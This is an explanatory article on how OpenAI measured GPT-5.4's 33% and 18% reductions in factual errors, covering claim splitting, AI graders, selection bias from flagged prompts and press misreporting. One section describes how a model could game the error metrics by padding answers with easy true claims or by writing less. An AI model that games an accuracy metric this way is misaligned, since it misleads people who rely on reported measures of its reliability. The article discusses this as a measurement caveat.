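# GPT-5.4's factual errors compared with GPT-5.2's

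## What OpenAI announced about GPT-5.4's accuracy

OpenAI released the large language model GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and said it makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI, individual claims in GPT-5.4's answers were 33% less likely to be false than those in GPT-5.2's, and full answers were 18% less likely to contain any errors.

Both figures come from one sentence in the launch announcement, in a passage about office work. OpenAI measured them "on a set of de-identified prompts where users flagged factual errors". A prompt is the message that a user types to the model, and "de-identified" means that OpenAI had removed details that pointed to the user. The figures therefore describe how the two models did on prompts where somebody had already reported a mistake, which are only some of what people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI also called GPT-5.4 "our most factual model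 yet", and this test is the only evidence for that in the announcement.

### The two models

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT so it would not fall behind Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The model had three versions: Instant for quick replies, Thinking for complex work such as coding or summarizing long documents, and Pro for hard questions where a better answer is worth the wait. A "thinking" or reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate text before it writes the answer the user sees.

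OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT as GPT-5.4 Thinking, along with a Pro version. It also offered the model in Codex, its coding agent, and through its API, which lets developers call the model from their own programs. GPT-5.4 Thinking replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking for ChatGPT Plus, Team and Pro subscribers on the day of release.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and the quick chat model GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, but OpenAI never made a GPT-5.3 Thinking. Its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) therefore uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main point of comparison. (A system card is the document of safety and reliability tests that OpenAI publishes with a model.) In the sentence with the 33% and 18% figures, OpenAI didn't specify which version of GPT-5.2 it meant, but Thinking is the most plausible reading.

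ChatGPT users can no longer compare the two models themselves. OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-5.2 Thinking from ChatGPT on 5 June 2026, but according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it retired all three GPT-5.2 versions on 12 June. By November 2026, the choices described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* were GPT-6 and GPT-5.6.

Developers can still test both models through the API. In late November 2026, OpenAI's API catalogue, *All models*, listed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 without marking either as deprecated, the status OpenAI gives a model once it has announced a shutdown date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable, so both should remain available into May 2027. A new test through the API would not replicate OpenAI's own, however. The announcement does not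 include the flagged prompts, and OpenAI cautioned that it ran its benchmarks in a research environment whose output can differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

### Claims, errors and rates

The two figures count different things, and a short invented answer shows what they are. Suppose that a user asks about the Forth Bridge in Scotland, including what it cost to paint in its first year, and a model replies:

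John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge, which carries trains across the Firth of Forth. Construction began in 1872, and the bridge opened in 1890. Baker explained the design in his 1891 memoir, *Iron over Water*. I don't know what it cost to paint the bridge in its first year.

A claim is one checkable statement within an answer, and a factual error is a false statement in a model's answer. This answer contains five claims, and the first three are true. The fourth is a factual error because construction began in 1882, and the fifth is one because the memoir does not exist.

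A hallucination is a false or invented statement presented as fact. Most people would call the memoir a hallucination. The wrong date also fits this definition because the answer states it without qualification. If the answer had read "possibly 1872, but check this", the date would still be a factual error but hardly a hallucination. Usage varies, and each test of language models has its own definition and way of counting. The last sentence of the reply is an abstention, which is an "I don't know" in place of an answer. An abstention adds no false claim, but it leaves the user without the information.

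The claim-level error rate is the share of all claims that are false. For the bridge answer alone it is two in five, or 40%; a real test pools the claims from many answers. The response-level error rate is the share of full answers that contain at least one false claim. Here the bridge answer simply counts as one bad answer, and it would count the same with one false claim or with all five. (Some tests count only major errors at this level.)

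OpenAI's percentages are relative reductions. A relative reduction is the fall in a rate as a share of its old value:

relative reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

The absolute reduction is the old rate minus the new one, in percentage points. The following numbers are invented to match OpenAI's relative reductions. Each model writes 100 answers with 20 claims each, for a total of 2,000 claims per model.

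| | Older model | Newer model | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims, out of 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 80 (4%) | 2 points | 33% |
| Answers with a false claim, out of 100 | 50 (50%) | 41 (41%) | 9 points | 18% |

Many other starting error rates would give the same relative reductions. The share of false claims would fall by 33% if it went from 30% to 20%, or from 0.6% to 0.4%. In the first case, a 20-claim answer from GPT-5.4 would contain four false claims on average. In the second, there would be about one false claim in every dozen such answers. Someone deciding how closely to check GPT-5.4's work would want to know which case is closer to the truth, but can't tell from the 33% figure.

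### What OpenAI left out

For most of its other tests OpenAI gave the score of each model. On GDPval, its test of professional tasks across 44 occupations, GPT-5.4 matched or beat human professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, against 70.9% for GPT-5.2. On OmniDocBench, a test of reading documents, the average error fell from 0.140 to 0.109, and anyone can work out from this that the relative reduction was 22%. The accuracy result has no such pair of numbers behind it, and the long tables at the end of the announcement have no row for it. The missing details are:

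- the error rates themselves, for claims and for full answers
- the number of prompts
- the margin of error
- the grader, meaning the person or the AI system that judged each claim true or false
- the reasoning effort, which is the setting for how long a model thinks before it answers, from none up to "xhigh"
- whether the models had web access, that is, whether they could search the web before answering

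The margin of error depends partly on the number of prompts. With 100 answers from each model, the nine-point gap between the invented response-level rates above (50% and 41%) would have a 95% margin of roughly 14 points either way, so chance alone could easily produce it. With 1,000 answers each, the margin would shrink to about four points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. (These margins treat the two sets of answers as independent. Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows the margin somewhat.) OpenAI has a very large number of ChatGPT conversations to draw on, and the test may well have been big enough, but readers can't check this from the announcement.

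The grader matters because a human expert using reference works and an AI grader may disagree about whether a doubtful claim is false. An AI grader is a language model that checks another model's claims, often using web search.

According to a closing note in the announcement, OpenAI ran the evaluations with reasoning effort set to xhigh "except where specified otherwise". It is unclear whether OpenAI meant the note to cover the accuracy test, and the setting varied between tests. OpenAI turned reasoning off for OmniDocBench. For GDPval, it ran GPT-5.4 at xhigh and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", which it described as a slightly lower level in ChatGPT. If the accuracy test had a similar mismatch, some of the improvement could come from GPT-5.4 reasoning for longer.

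The GPT-5.2 baseline also changed over the winter. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and accidentally lowered Extended as well. It reduced Standard slightly further on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. Subscribers using Extended in late January therefore got less reasoning than they had in December. OpenAI also says that thinking time is not directly comparable across models because it tunes each one separately. Using the same setting for both models would therefore not guarantee an equal comparison.

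Web access can change results more than a change of model does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.4 scored 39.8% without tools and 52.1% with them. Without tools, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were about five points apart, less than half of what the tools added. OpenAI acknowledged that scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, also reflected changes to its search system and the internet, because it tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2. The same caution would apply to the 33% and 18% figures if the models could search and OpenAI tested them months apart.

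### How the press shortened it

Some outlets reported OpenAI's whole statement, but more left out the condition that the figures came from flagged prompts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quoted the sentence that mentions the flagged prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* gave both percentages as plain comparisons with GPT-5.2. The Next Web (2026) did the same, but warned readers that the numbers were OpenAI's own. *OpenAI reclaims benchmark lead with GPT-5.4 release*, on the trade site Techstrong.ai, reported the 33% and attributed it to internal metrics, but didn't say where the prompts came from.

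TechCrunch's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with Pro and Thinking versions* reported that the model was 33% less likely to make errors in individual claims and that its responses were 18% less likely to contain errors. It did not mention the flagged prompts, but it kept the distinction between claims and responses. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *GPT-5.4* cited TechCrunch for "a 33% reduction in factual errors compared to GPT-5.2". This left out the 18% figure and changed a lower chance that any one claim is false into a lower number of errors. OpenAI had not reported a reduction in the number of errors, which also depends on how many claims each model makes.

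## How the test behind the 33% and 18% figures works

OpenAI's launch announcement describes how this test was run in only one clause, so most of the procedure is inferred from what the company wrote about other models. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes an AI grader with web access. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after GPT-5.4 came out, defines the flagged conversations. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for a quick chat model, covers both the flagged conversations and the grader. The oldest of these cards, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives the most detailed account of a grader. Its appendix includes the instructions OpenAI gave to one, though for a different set of prompts.

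| Step | Stated for GPT-5.4 | Inferred from documents on other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Collect conversations | Users had flagged factual errors | The flagged answers came from earlier models |
| 2. Remove identifying details | Yes | |
| 3. Have each model answer | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both answered | Each wrote a new final answer to the same conversation |
| 4. Split answers into claims | Only that OpenAI counted "individual claims" | An AI grader lists the claims |
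| 5. Check each claim | Nothing | An AI grader searches the web |
| 6. Compute two rates | Share of claims that are false; share of full answers with any error | OpenAI pools the claims from all answers |

The March test very likely used an AI grader with web access. OpenAI used one in December 2025 and again in May 2026, the second time on flagged conversations. If the March test was different, the company must have dropped the method and then gone back to it.

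### From a flagged conversation to two new answers

The test uses ChatGPT conversations in which a user reported a factual error. OpenAI says these users were talking to its "prior models" and describes the conversations as especially prone to hallucination. The error reports are used only to select the conversations. The grader looks for errors anywhere in the new answers, so a model that avoids the reported mistake but makes a different one is still counted as making an error.

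OpenAI then de-identifies the conversations, which can affect the results. In a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that de-identification was causing false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other. OpenAI didn't explain how, but one plausible way is that software replaces a real company's name with a placeholder, the model answers as if the placeholder were a company, and the checker finds nothing to support the model's claims.

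Next, each model answers. OpenAI used the word "prompts" in the GPT-5.4 announcement and "conversations" in the later system cards. These may well mean the same thing, since a prompt can be everything in a conversation up to and including the user's last message. For a safety check in the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI had the new model rewrite only the final answer in real conversations. The flagged-conversation test probably works the same way.

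The settings for this step are harder to infer because OpenAI's practice varied. In December, it measured GPT‑5.2's accuracy on ChatGPT queries with maximum reasoning effort and search turned on (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). Two days before GPT‑5.4 came out, it released GPT‑5.3 Instant with results on flagged conversations both with and without web access. The improvement was more than twice as large with web access as without it (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). OpenAI gave only one pair of figures for GPT‑5.4.

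### How an AI grader splits and checks an answer

The grading instructions in the GPT-5 card are the best guide to what OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT conversations does, though they were for prompts from two public benchmarks and the details may differ. The benchmark grader was OpenAI o3, an earlier reasoning model, and it worked in two stages.

In the first stage, o3 receives the prompt and the answer and lists the factual claims in the answer. Each claim has to be a single sentence that makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. o3 skips fiction and anything unrelated to the subject of the prompt, and it lists a repeated claim only once. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer to "Who is Barack Obama?" yields six claims, including that he is a politician and, separately, that he is an attorney. A long answer could yield up to 100 claims.

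In the second stage, other instances of o3 that can browse the web check the claims in groups of ten, with the prompt and the full answer for context. They are told to run one to three searches per claim and label it true, false or unsure, giving their reasoning and the web pages that support it. Because the first stage may have reworded a claim badly, they are also told not to count an error if the evidence contradicts the claim as listed but not the original answer.

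When the tested model has no web access, the grader gets an extra instruction to ignore statements about what is available online. Otherwise the grader could mark the model wrong for writing that no reliable information exists on the web, which the model had no way to check.

The invented answer about the Forth Bridge shows how much depends on these rules. Counted as five claims, it had an error rate of 40%. A grader that followed the Obama example would probably list eight:

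- John Fowler designed the Forth Bridge.
- Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge.
- The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth.
- Construction of the Forth Bridge began in 1872. (false)
- The Forth Bridge opened in 1890.
- Baker wrote a memoir called *Iron over Water*. (false)
- *Iron over Water* came out in 1891. (false)
- Baker explained the bridge's design in *Iron over Water*. (false)

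Now half the claims are false, although the answer hasn't changed. The invented memoir has turned from one error into three.

The memoir is also hard to refute. A search will quickly find the real starting date of 1882, but probably no web page says that Baker never wrote *Iron over Water*. A cautious grader could mark all three memoir claims "unsure". That would leave one false claim, which is 12.5% of all eight claims, or 20% of the five the grader reached a verdict on. OpenAI didn't explain in the GPT-5 card which total it uses.

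An absolute claim-level error rate means little without the counting rules. A relative reduction is more reliable because the same rules apply to both models, provided that the grader applies them with equal consistency and accuracy to both models' answers.

### Where claim-by-claim checking came from

OpenAI adapted this method from published research. Many older tests of factual knowledge used short questions with one right answer, a format that doesn't suit long replies containing both true and false statements.

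In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore. They had language models write biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts", and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score was the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. This gave partly correct answers partial credit, but a true statement missing from Wikipedia counted against the model.

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the idea in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions written by a language model. The questions ask for detailed answers about particular things, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. They published it with an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses a language model to split an answer into facts, rewrite each fact to stand alone, discard the irrelevant ones and look up the rest with Google Search. OpenAI's two-stage grader closely resembles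 SAFE, and for the GPT-5 card OpenAI took its prompts from both LongFact and FActScore.

If a measure counts only the share of facts that are correct, a model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore also give credit for the number of supported facts, up to a chosen target. OpenAI's claim-level error rate does not account for this number, so the 33% could partly reflect GPT-5.4 making fewer or safer claims.

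### Why 33% and 18% can both hold

The last step is to calculate the two rates. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI calculated the claim-level rate as the percentage of false claims "across responses", so an answer with 40 claims counts as much as four answers with ten claims each. The response-level rate gives every answer the same weight.

OpenAI has also changed what it counts as a bad answer. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, only a major error made an answer bad. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI referred to answers that contain "any errors", and the GPT-5.5 Instant card has the same broad definition. The 18% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the response-level results in the two older cards.

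To see how the two rates relate, suppose that every answer contains n claims and that each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others. A single claim is true with probability 1 − p, and all n are true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an answer contains ten claims and each has a 15% chance of being false, about 80% of answers contain an error. If that chance falls to 10%, a relative reduction of 33%, about 65% of answers still contain an error, a relative reduction of only 19%. These reductions are very close to the 33% and 18% that OpenAI reported. The share of answers with errors falls less because many of the older model's bad answers contained two or three false claims, and an answer that goes from three false claims to one still counts as bad.

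The same pair of figures can also arise when errors are less common to begin with but the newer model makes more claims per answer, as in the second row of the table below. The third row has the same error rates as the second, without the extra claims.

| Invented case | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answers with an error | Response-level reduction | False claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
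| Common errors | 10 → 10 | 15% → 10% | 80.3% → 65.1% | 19% | 1.5 → 1.0 (33% fewer) |
| Rarer errors, more claims | 10 → 12 | 5% → 3.35% | 40.1% → 33.6% | 16% | 0.50 → 0.40 (20% fewer) |
| Rarer errors, same number of claims | 10 → 10 | 5% → 3.35% | 40.1% → 28.9% | 28% | 0.50 → 0.335 (33% fewer) |

When errors are rare, most answers with errors contain only one false claim, and correcting it makes the whole answer error-free. The percentage reductions in false claims and in answers with errors are then similar. For example, if each answer contains ten claims and the share of false claims falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, both reductions are about 33%.

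If errors are independent and the number of claims stays the same, the "common errors" explanation can account for a gap as wide as 33% against 18% only if roughly 80% of GPT-5.2's answers contained an error. On a broader set of ChatGPT queries in December, OpenAI found errors in 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with search and 12.0% without. Flagged prompts are harder, since each has already led some model to make an error, but 80% would still be a remarkable rate. It seems more likely that at least one of the two assumptions is wrong.

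### Errors that come in clusters

The less reliable assumption is that false claims are independent of each other. They tend to occur together in the same answer, so the formula overstates how many answers contain at least one. For example, the three false claims about Baker's memoir all came from one fabrication, and a model that confuses two people with the same name can get nearly everything in a biography wrong.

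Take 100 answers with ten claims each, and 150 false claims among the 1,000. If the errors were independent, about 80 answers would contain at least one. But they could also sit in just 30 answers, five in each. Suppose a newer model makes 100 false claims, which is 33% fewer. What happens to the response-level rate depends on which ones have gone:

- If the newer model has 25 bad answers with four false claims each, the response-level rate has fallen by 17%.
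- If it has 20 bad answers with five false claims each, the response-level rate has fallen by 33%.

In the first case the model mostly reduced the number of errors in each cluster, and in the second it eliminated whole clusters. Clustering can therefore produce a gap like OpenAI's even when most answers contain no errors and are no longer than before, but it doesn't always do so.

A simple identity holds whether errors cluster or not, as long as the claim-level rate pools all claims:

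claims per answer × claim-level rate = response-level rate × false claims per bad answer

The average number of false claims per answer equals the claim-level error rate times the number of claims per answer. It also equals the response-level error rate times the average number of false claims in each answer that has errors. OpenAI's figures mean that the claim-level rate fell to 0.67 of its GPT-5.2 value and the response-level rate to 0.82. If GPT-5.4 made as many claims per answer as GPT-5.2, its answers with errors must have contained about 18% fewer false claims each, since 0.67 / 0.82 is about 0.82. This matches the 18% drop in the response-level rate only by coincidence. If GPT-5.4 made about 22% more claims per answer, its answers with errors contained as many false claims each as GPT-5.2's, but a smaller share of its answers had errors.

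### Fewer errors or a lower rate of error

If each claim is 33% less likely to be false, an answer doesn't necessarily contain 33% fewer false claims. In the case with rarer errors and more claims, the share of claims that were false fell by 33%, but each answer made 20% more claims, so it had only about 20% fewer false ones. Wikipedia's "33% reduction in factual errors" is correct only if the number of claims per answer stayed the same. If GPT-5.4 had made 49% more claims per answer than GPT-5.2, it would have made about as many errors per answer.

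Adding easy claims also lowers the claim-level rate. Suppose the Forth Bridge answer also said that the bridge is red, is made of steel and stands near Edinburgh. All three claims are true and relevant enough for a grader to count. On the original count, the answer would now have two false claims out of eight instead of two out of five. Its claim-level rate would drop from 40% to 25%, a relative reduction of 37.5%, even though it still contained both mistakes.

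This kind of padding can't lower the response-level rate, because adding claims to an answer doesn't remove its errors. But a model can lower that rate by writing less. At a constant 5% chance of error per claim, cutting answers from ten claims to seven would reduce it by 25%. This is a good reason to report both rates, as OpenAI did, since padding alone can't explain the 18% drop in the response-level rate and indiscriminate trimming can't explain the 33% drop in the claim-level rate. A model could lower both by leaving out its least certain claims, which would make its answers more reliable but less informative.

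OpenAI has previously published the data needed to separate these effects. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the GPT-5 system card includes the average number of correct claims per answer. o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per answer, and 12.7% of its claims were false. gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, averaged 7.2 correct claims, and 4.5% of its claims were false. An average o3 answer therefore contained about 1.12 false claims, and an average gpt-5-thinking answer about 0.34. The share of claims that were false fell by 65%, and the number of false claims per answer fell by 70%.

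The difference was larger for the quick models. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the claim-level rate fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, a 26% drop, while correct claims per answer fell from 6.8 to 5.9. That works out to 38% fewer false claims per answer. In both comparisons, the newer model made fewer claims per answer, including slightly fewer correct ones, so false claims per answer fell by more than the claim-level rate did.

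GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by 23% at the claim level but 3% at the response level, a gap OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.5 making more factual claims per answer. GPT-5.4 may also make more claims per answer than GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's figures on answer length conflict. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reported that answers on HealthBench, its test on health conversations, averaged 2,676 characters for GPT-5.2 and 3,311 for GPT-5.4, an increase of 24%. Seven weeks later, after updating its implementation of HealthBench, OpenAI reported 2,645 and 2,275, a decrease of 14%.

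If the number of claims had changed in proportion to these character counts, the 33% lower rate of false claims would mean 17% fewer false claims per answer on the March figures and 42% fewer on the April ones. But character counts are only a rough guide to the number of claims, and health conversations may not resemble the flagged ones.

### The numbers that would decide between the explanations

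Readers could tell the explanations apart if they knew each model's claim-level error rate, response-level error rate and average number of claims per answer, all on the flagged prompts.

- If about 80% of GPT-5.2's answers contained an error and the number of claims hardly changed, errors were simply so common that many improved answers still had one left.
- If GPT-5.4 made around 20% more claims per answer, the extra claims account for most of the gap, and users saw roughly 20% fewer false claims per answer, not 33%.
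- If the number of claims hardly changed and far fewer than 80% of GPT-5.2's answers were bad, the errors were clustered, and GPT-5.4 thinned out the clusters more than it removed them.

A mixture is also possible, and the same numbers would show how much each part contributed. OpenAI should be able to produce them easily, because calculating a claim-level rate already requires a grader to list and count the claims.

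## How the choice of prompts and grader can shift the result

If a test uses only prompts that an older model got wrong, a newer model can look better on it without being better overall. Suppose two models each make an error on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 50 of those prompts are the same for both. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts the older model got wrong, the newer model will err on 50 of them. It will appear to make half as many errors as the older model, because its other 50 errors were on prompts the tester discarded. If the tester had instead kept the 100 prompts the newer model got wrong, the older model would have appeared to make half as many errors.

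### Three ways to run the test

The size of this bias depends on which model's answers the users flagged and whether the tester reruns the older model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the older model won't repeat every error. The table continues the example on the assumption that the older model repeats 80 out of 100 errors.

| Design | Older model's errors on 100 prompts | Newer model's errors | Apparent reduction |
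| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare new answers with the older model's original flagged answers | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Run both models on prompts flagged on the older model | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| Run both models on prompts flagged on a third, still older model | 50 | 50 | None |

Comparing against the original answers is the most misleading, because all of them count as wrong from the start. Even the older model would beat its own original answers by 20% if it answered the same prompts again. This is regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time.

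Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured the effect in a benchmark where coding agents attempt tasks with and without "skills", folders of instructions for a kind of work. In cases picked because agents had scored at least 80% without skills, adding skills appeared to lower scores by 16.1 percentage points, but the loss was only 0.5 points on runs not used to pick the cases. In cases picked because skills appeared to lower the score, the loss was 56.2 points at first and 9.9 points on the other runs. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the reverse effect on leaderboards, where sorting models by score selects for good luck as well as ability.

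Running both models again removes the older model's bad luck but not its particular weak spots. If the models are equally good overall, the apparent reduction is:

1 − (newer model's errors / errors the older model repeats)

If the newer model makes 50 errors, the reduction in errors is zero if the older model repeats 50 of its 100 errors, 17% if it repeats 60, and 50% if it repeats all of them. There is no bias if each prompt is equally hard for both models.

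There is good evidence that models have weak spots of their own. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 language models to filter the easy questions out of four existing tests. The remaining questions were harder for nearly all the models, but the model that had done the filtering usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. They found signs of the same effect in tests where people had written questions to fool a particular model. On two sets written to fool RoBERTa-large, most models did about as well as random guessing, and RoBERTa-large did markedly worse. These were small models choosing from a few fixed answers, so the effect may differ in size for ChatGPT, but I expect it to run in the same direction.

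Prompts flagged on a third model, such as GPT-5.1, are the fairest choice only if the two tested models resemble that model equally. GPT-5.2 may well resemble GPT-5.1 more than GPT-5.4 does. If that similarity led to 55 errors from GPT-5.2 and 50 from GPT-5.4, the apparent reduction would be 9%.

OpenAI has not said which design it used for GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.4* does not identify the model that gave the flagged answers or the source of GPT-5.2's error rates. GPT-5.2 had been out for almost three months when OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, so it could have given many of the flagged answers.

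A comparison with the original answers is the least likely of the three. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.2 system card that its figures for older models come from their latest versions, which suggests that it normally reruns those models. The 18% figure is also evidence against such a comparison. If every GPT-5.2 answer had counted as wrong from the start, GPT-5.4 would have erred on about 82% of the prompts, which seems too many.

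It also matters whether both models answered under the same conditions. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's ChatGPT traffic and compared the rates of several kinds of misbehavior with those in real use. The simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5, which is equivalent to a 33% reduction, even though the model was the same. Some of the difference was noise, and the rates were for rare behaviors, not false claims. Still, it is a good reason not to compare one model's live answers with another's simulated ones.

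The selection bias is strongest for the specific error that a user reported. OpenAI began counting repeats of that error separately in the GPT-5.6 card, and GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 was much clearer for repeats than for all errors. Both GPT-5.4 figures cover all errors in an answer, which should reduce the bias.

Training GPT-5.4 on the flagged conversations could also have biased the result. OpenAI trains its models partly on information from users, and it has not said whether it included these conversations. OpenAI disclosed a similar overlap in the GPT-5.2 card, where two security tests came from the same data as the training material, and warned that those tests didn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

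### Errors that users don't report

Users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone given the wrong opening hours for a restaurant finds out when the door is locked, but someone who reads a plausible but false date in a history essay probably never does. In *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, Al-Sibai quoted a user who wondered how often they had accepted false information without checking it.

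Testing on errors that users flagged can overstate or understate a new model's improvement if it reduces one kind of error more than another. Suppose that half of a model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that users report one in five of the obvious ones but only one in 50 of the subtle ones. The flagged set then has ten obvious errors for each subtle one. If the newer model halves the obvious errors and makes just as many subtle ones, its errors fall by 25% overall but by 45% on the flagged set. If it halves only the subtle errors, its errors again fall by 25% overall, but by less than 5% on the flagged set.

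The grader can catch subtle errors in the conversations included in the test, but it can't correct for the test leaving out conversations in which nobody noticed an error. Users can also mistakenly flag true statements, which adds prompts that weren't especially hard.

### Why flagged prompts are still useful

The prompts come from real people and include any earlier context and follow-ups, unlike the questions in LongFact. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.5 card that it wanted to focus on cases where factual errors were harming users' experience.

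Flagged prompts also leave more room for improvement. With web access, GPT-5.2 Thinking already had under 1% false claims in each of five subject areas that OpenAI checked on ordinary prompts. Suppose that a newer model cuts a 1% error rate by a third. A tester would need nearly 6,000 claims from each model before the difference exceeded its 95% margin of error. If the rate started at 15%, about 330 claims would do. (Both numbers treat claims as independent; clustered errors would raise them.)

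OpenAI has made the same choice in its safety tests. When its older tests of disallowed content became too easy, it built new ones around cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautioned that the error rates don't describe average traffic. A difficult test is a sensible way to find out whether a model has improved, but it doesn't show how much the model has improved on everyday questions.

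### What a grader's mistakes do to the percentages

A grader can miss a false claim, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a true claim as false. If e is the true error rate, m the share of false claims that the grader misses and f the share of true claims that it wrongly marks as false, then:

measured rate = e × (1 − m) + (1 − e) × f

When a grader marks true claims as false, GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-5.2 looks smaller than it is. The table is based on a hypothetical grader that catches every false claim but also marks 2% of true claims as false, and on answers with ten independent claims each.

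| | True rates | Measured rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim level | 6% → 4% (33% lower) | 7.9% → 5.9% (25% lower) |
| Response level | 46.1% → 33.5% (27% lower) | 56.0% → 45.7% (18% lower) |

The false alarms add almost the same amount to both models' error rates, so the gap between the rates becomes a smaller percentage of GPT-5.2's rate. OpenAI's 33% could therefore be an underestimate. If the same grader measured GPT-5.2's rate at 7.9% and GPT-5.4's at 33% below that, the true reduction would be 44%.

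Grader mistakes affect the error rate for full answers more than the rate for individual claims, because the grader can wrongly flag any of the claims in an answer. If it wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims, it would find an error in about 18% of error-free answers with ten claims each.

This is another reason to use difficult prompts. With the same grader, a true fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.67% would show up as a reduction of only 11%, while a fall from 15% to 10% would show up as 29%.

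Missed errors distort the comparison less. If the grader misses 30% of each model's false claims and raises no false alarms, the measured error rates are 4.2% and 2.8% instead of 6% and 4%, but the reduction is still 33%.

Unequal treatment of the two models is more serious, because it can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose both models have a true error rate of 6%, but the grader also marks as false 3% of the older model's true claims and 1% of the newer model's. The measured error rates would be 8.8% and 6.9%, a reduction of 21%. A difference in style or length could cause this, for example if the older model adds more details that are true but hard to confirm.

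### How reliable AI graders are

AI graders do very well when they only have to compare a short answer with a known correct one. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash separately graded 400 short answers this way. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.93 for every pair of graders.

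The instructions matter more once an answer contains extra details. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven AI graders, including GPT-5.4, on 900 answers. Three small open models had each answered the same 300 questions from public tests. One person checked all 900 answers for factual correctness and a second person checked 300 of them. The two agreed strongly (κ = 0.81).

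The AI graders all saw the question's short reference answer but had different instructions. Under the strict instructions, a grader had to count anything the reference didn't support as a hallucination. Under another set, it had to count only contradictions and false specific claims. If the question is who designed the Forth Bridge and the reference gives only the two names, an answer that adds the correct opening year fails under the strict instructions but passes under the other set.

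| Grader and instructions | Correct answers marked as hallucinated (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |

Of the seven graders, GPT-5.4 was the most prone to false alarms under the strict instructions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the least. Since both are highly capable, Valjakka and colleagues concluded that capability alone doesn't make a grader apply the intended standard. A longer version of the factual-correctness instructions made little further difference.

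These error rates can hide most of a real improvement. If one model hallucinated in 30% of its answers and another in 20%, the true reduction would be 33%. A grader with GPT-5.4's error rates from the table would measure a reduction of 20% under the factual-correctness instructions and only 3% under the strict ones.

OpenAI's grader searches the web instead of relying on a short reference, so it should confirm many more true details. But it still needs a rule for claims it can't confirm, and OpenAI has not published the rule it used in March.

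A grader that does well on one test may not do well on another. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer science exams, found that the ranking of AI graders changed from one exam to the other, and recommends checking a grader on the exam it will grade.

The GPT-5 system card reports a check of an earlier grader on ChatGPT answers, in which people who independently judged the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. The 25% disagreement is much larger than the 4.5% error rate that the test found for gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to be right and had caught errors that the people missed. This is reassuring about missed errors, but OpenAI did not report how often the grader marked correct claims as wrong. It has published no similar check of the grader for the GPT-5.4 test.

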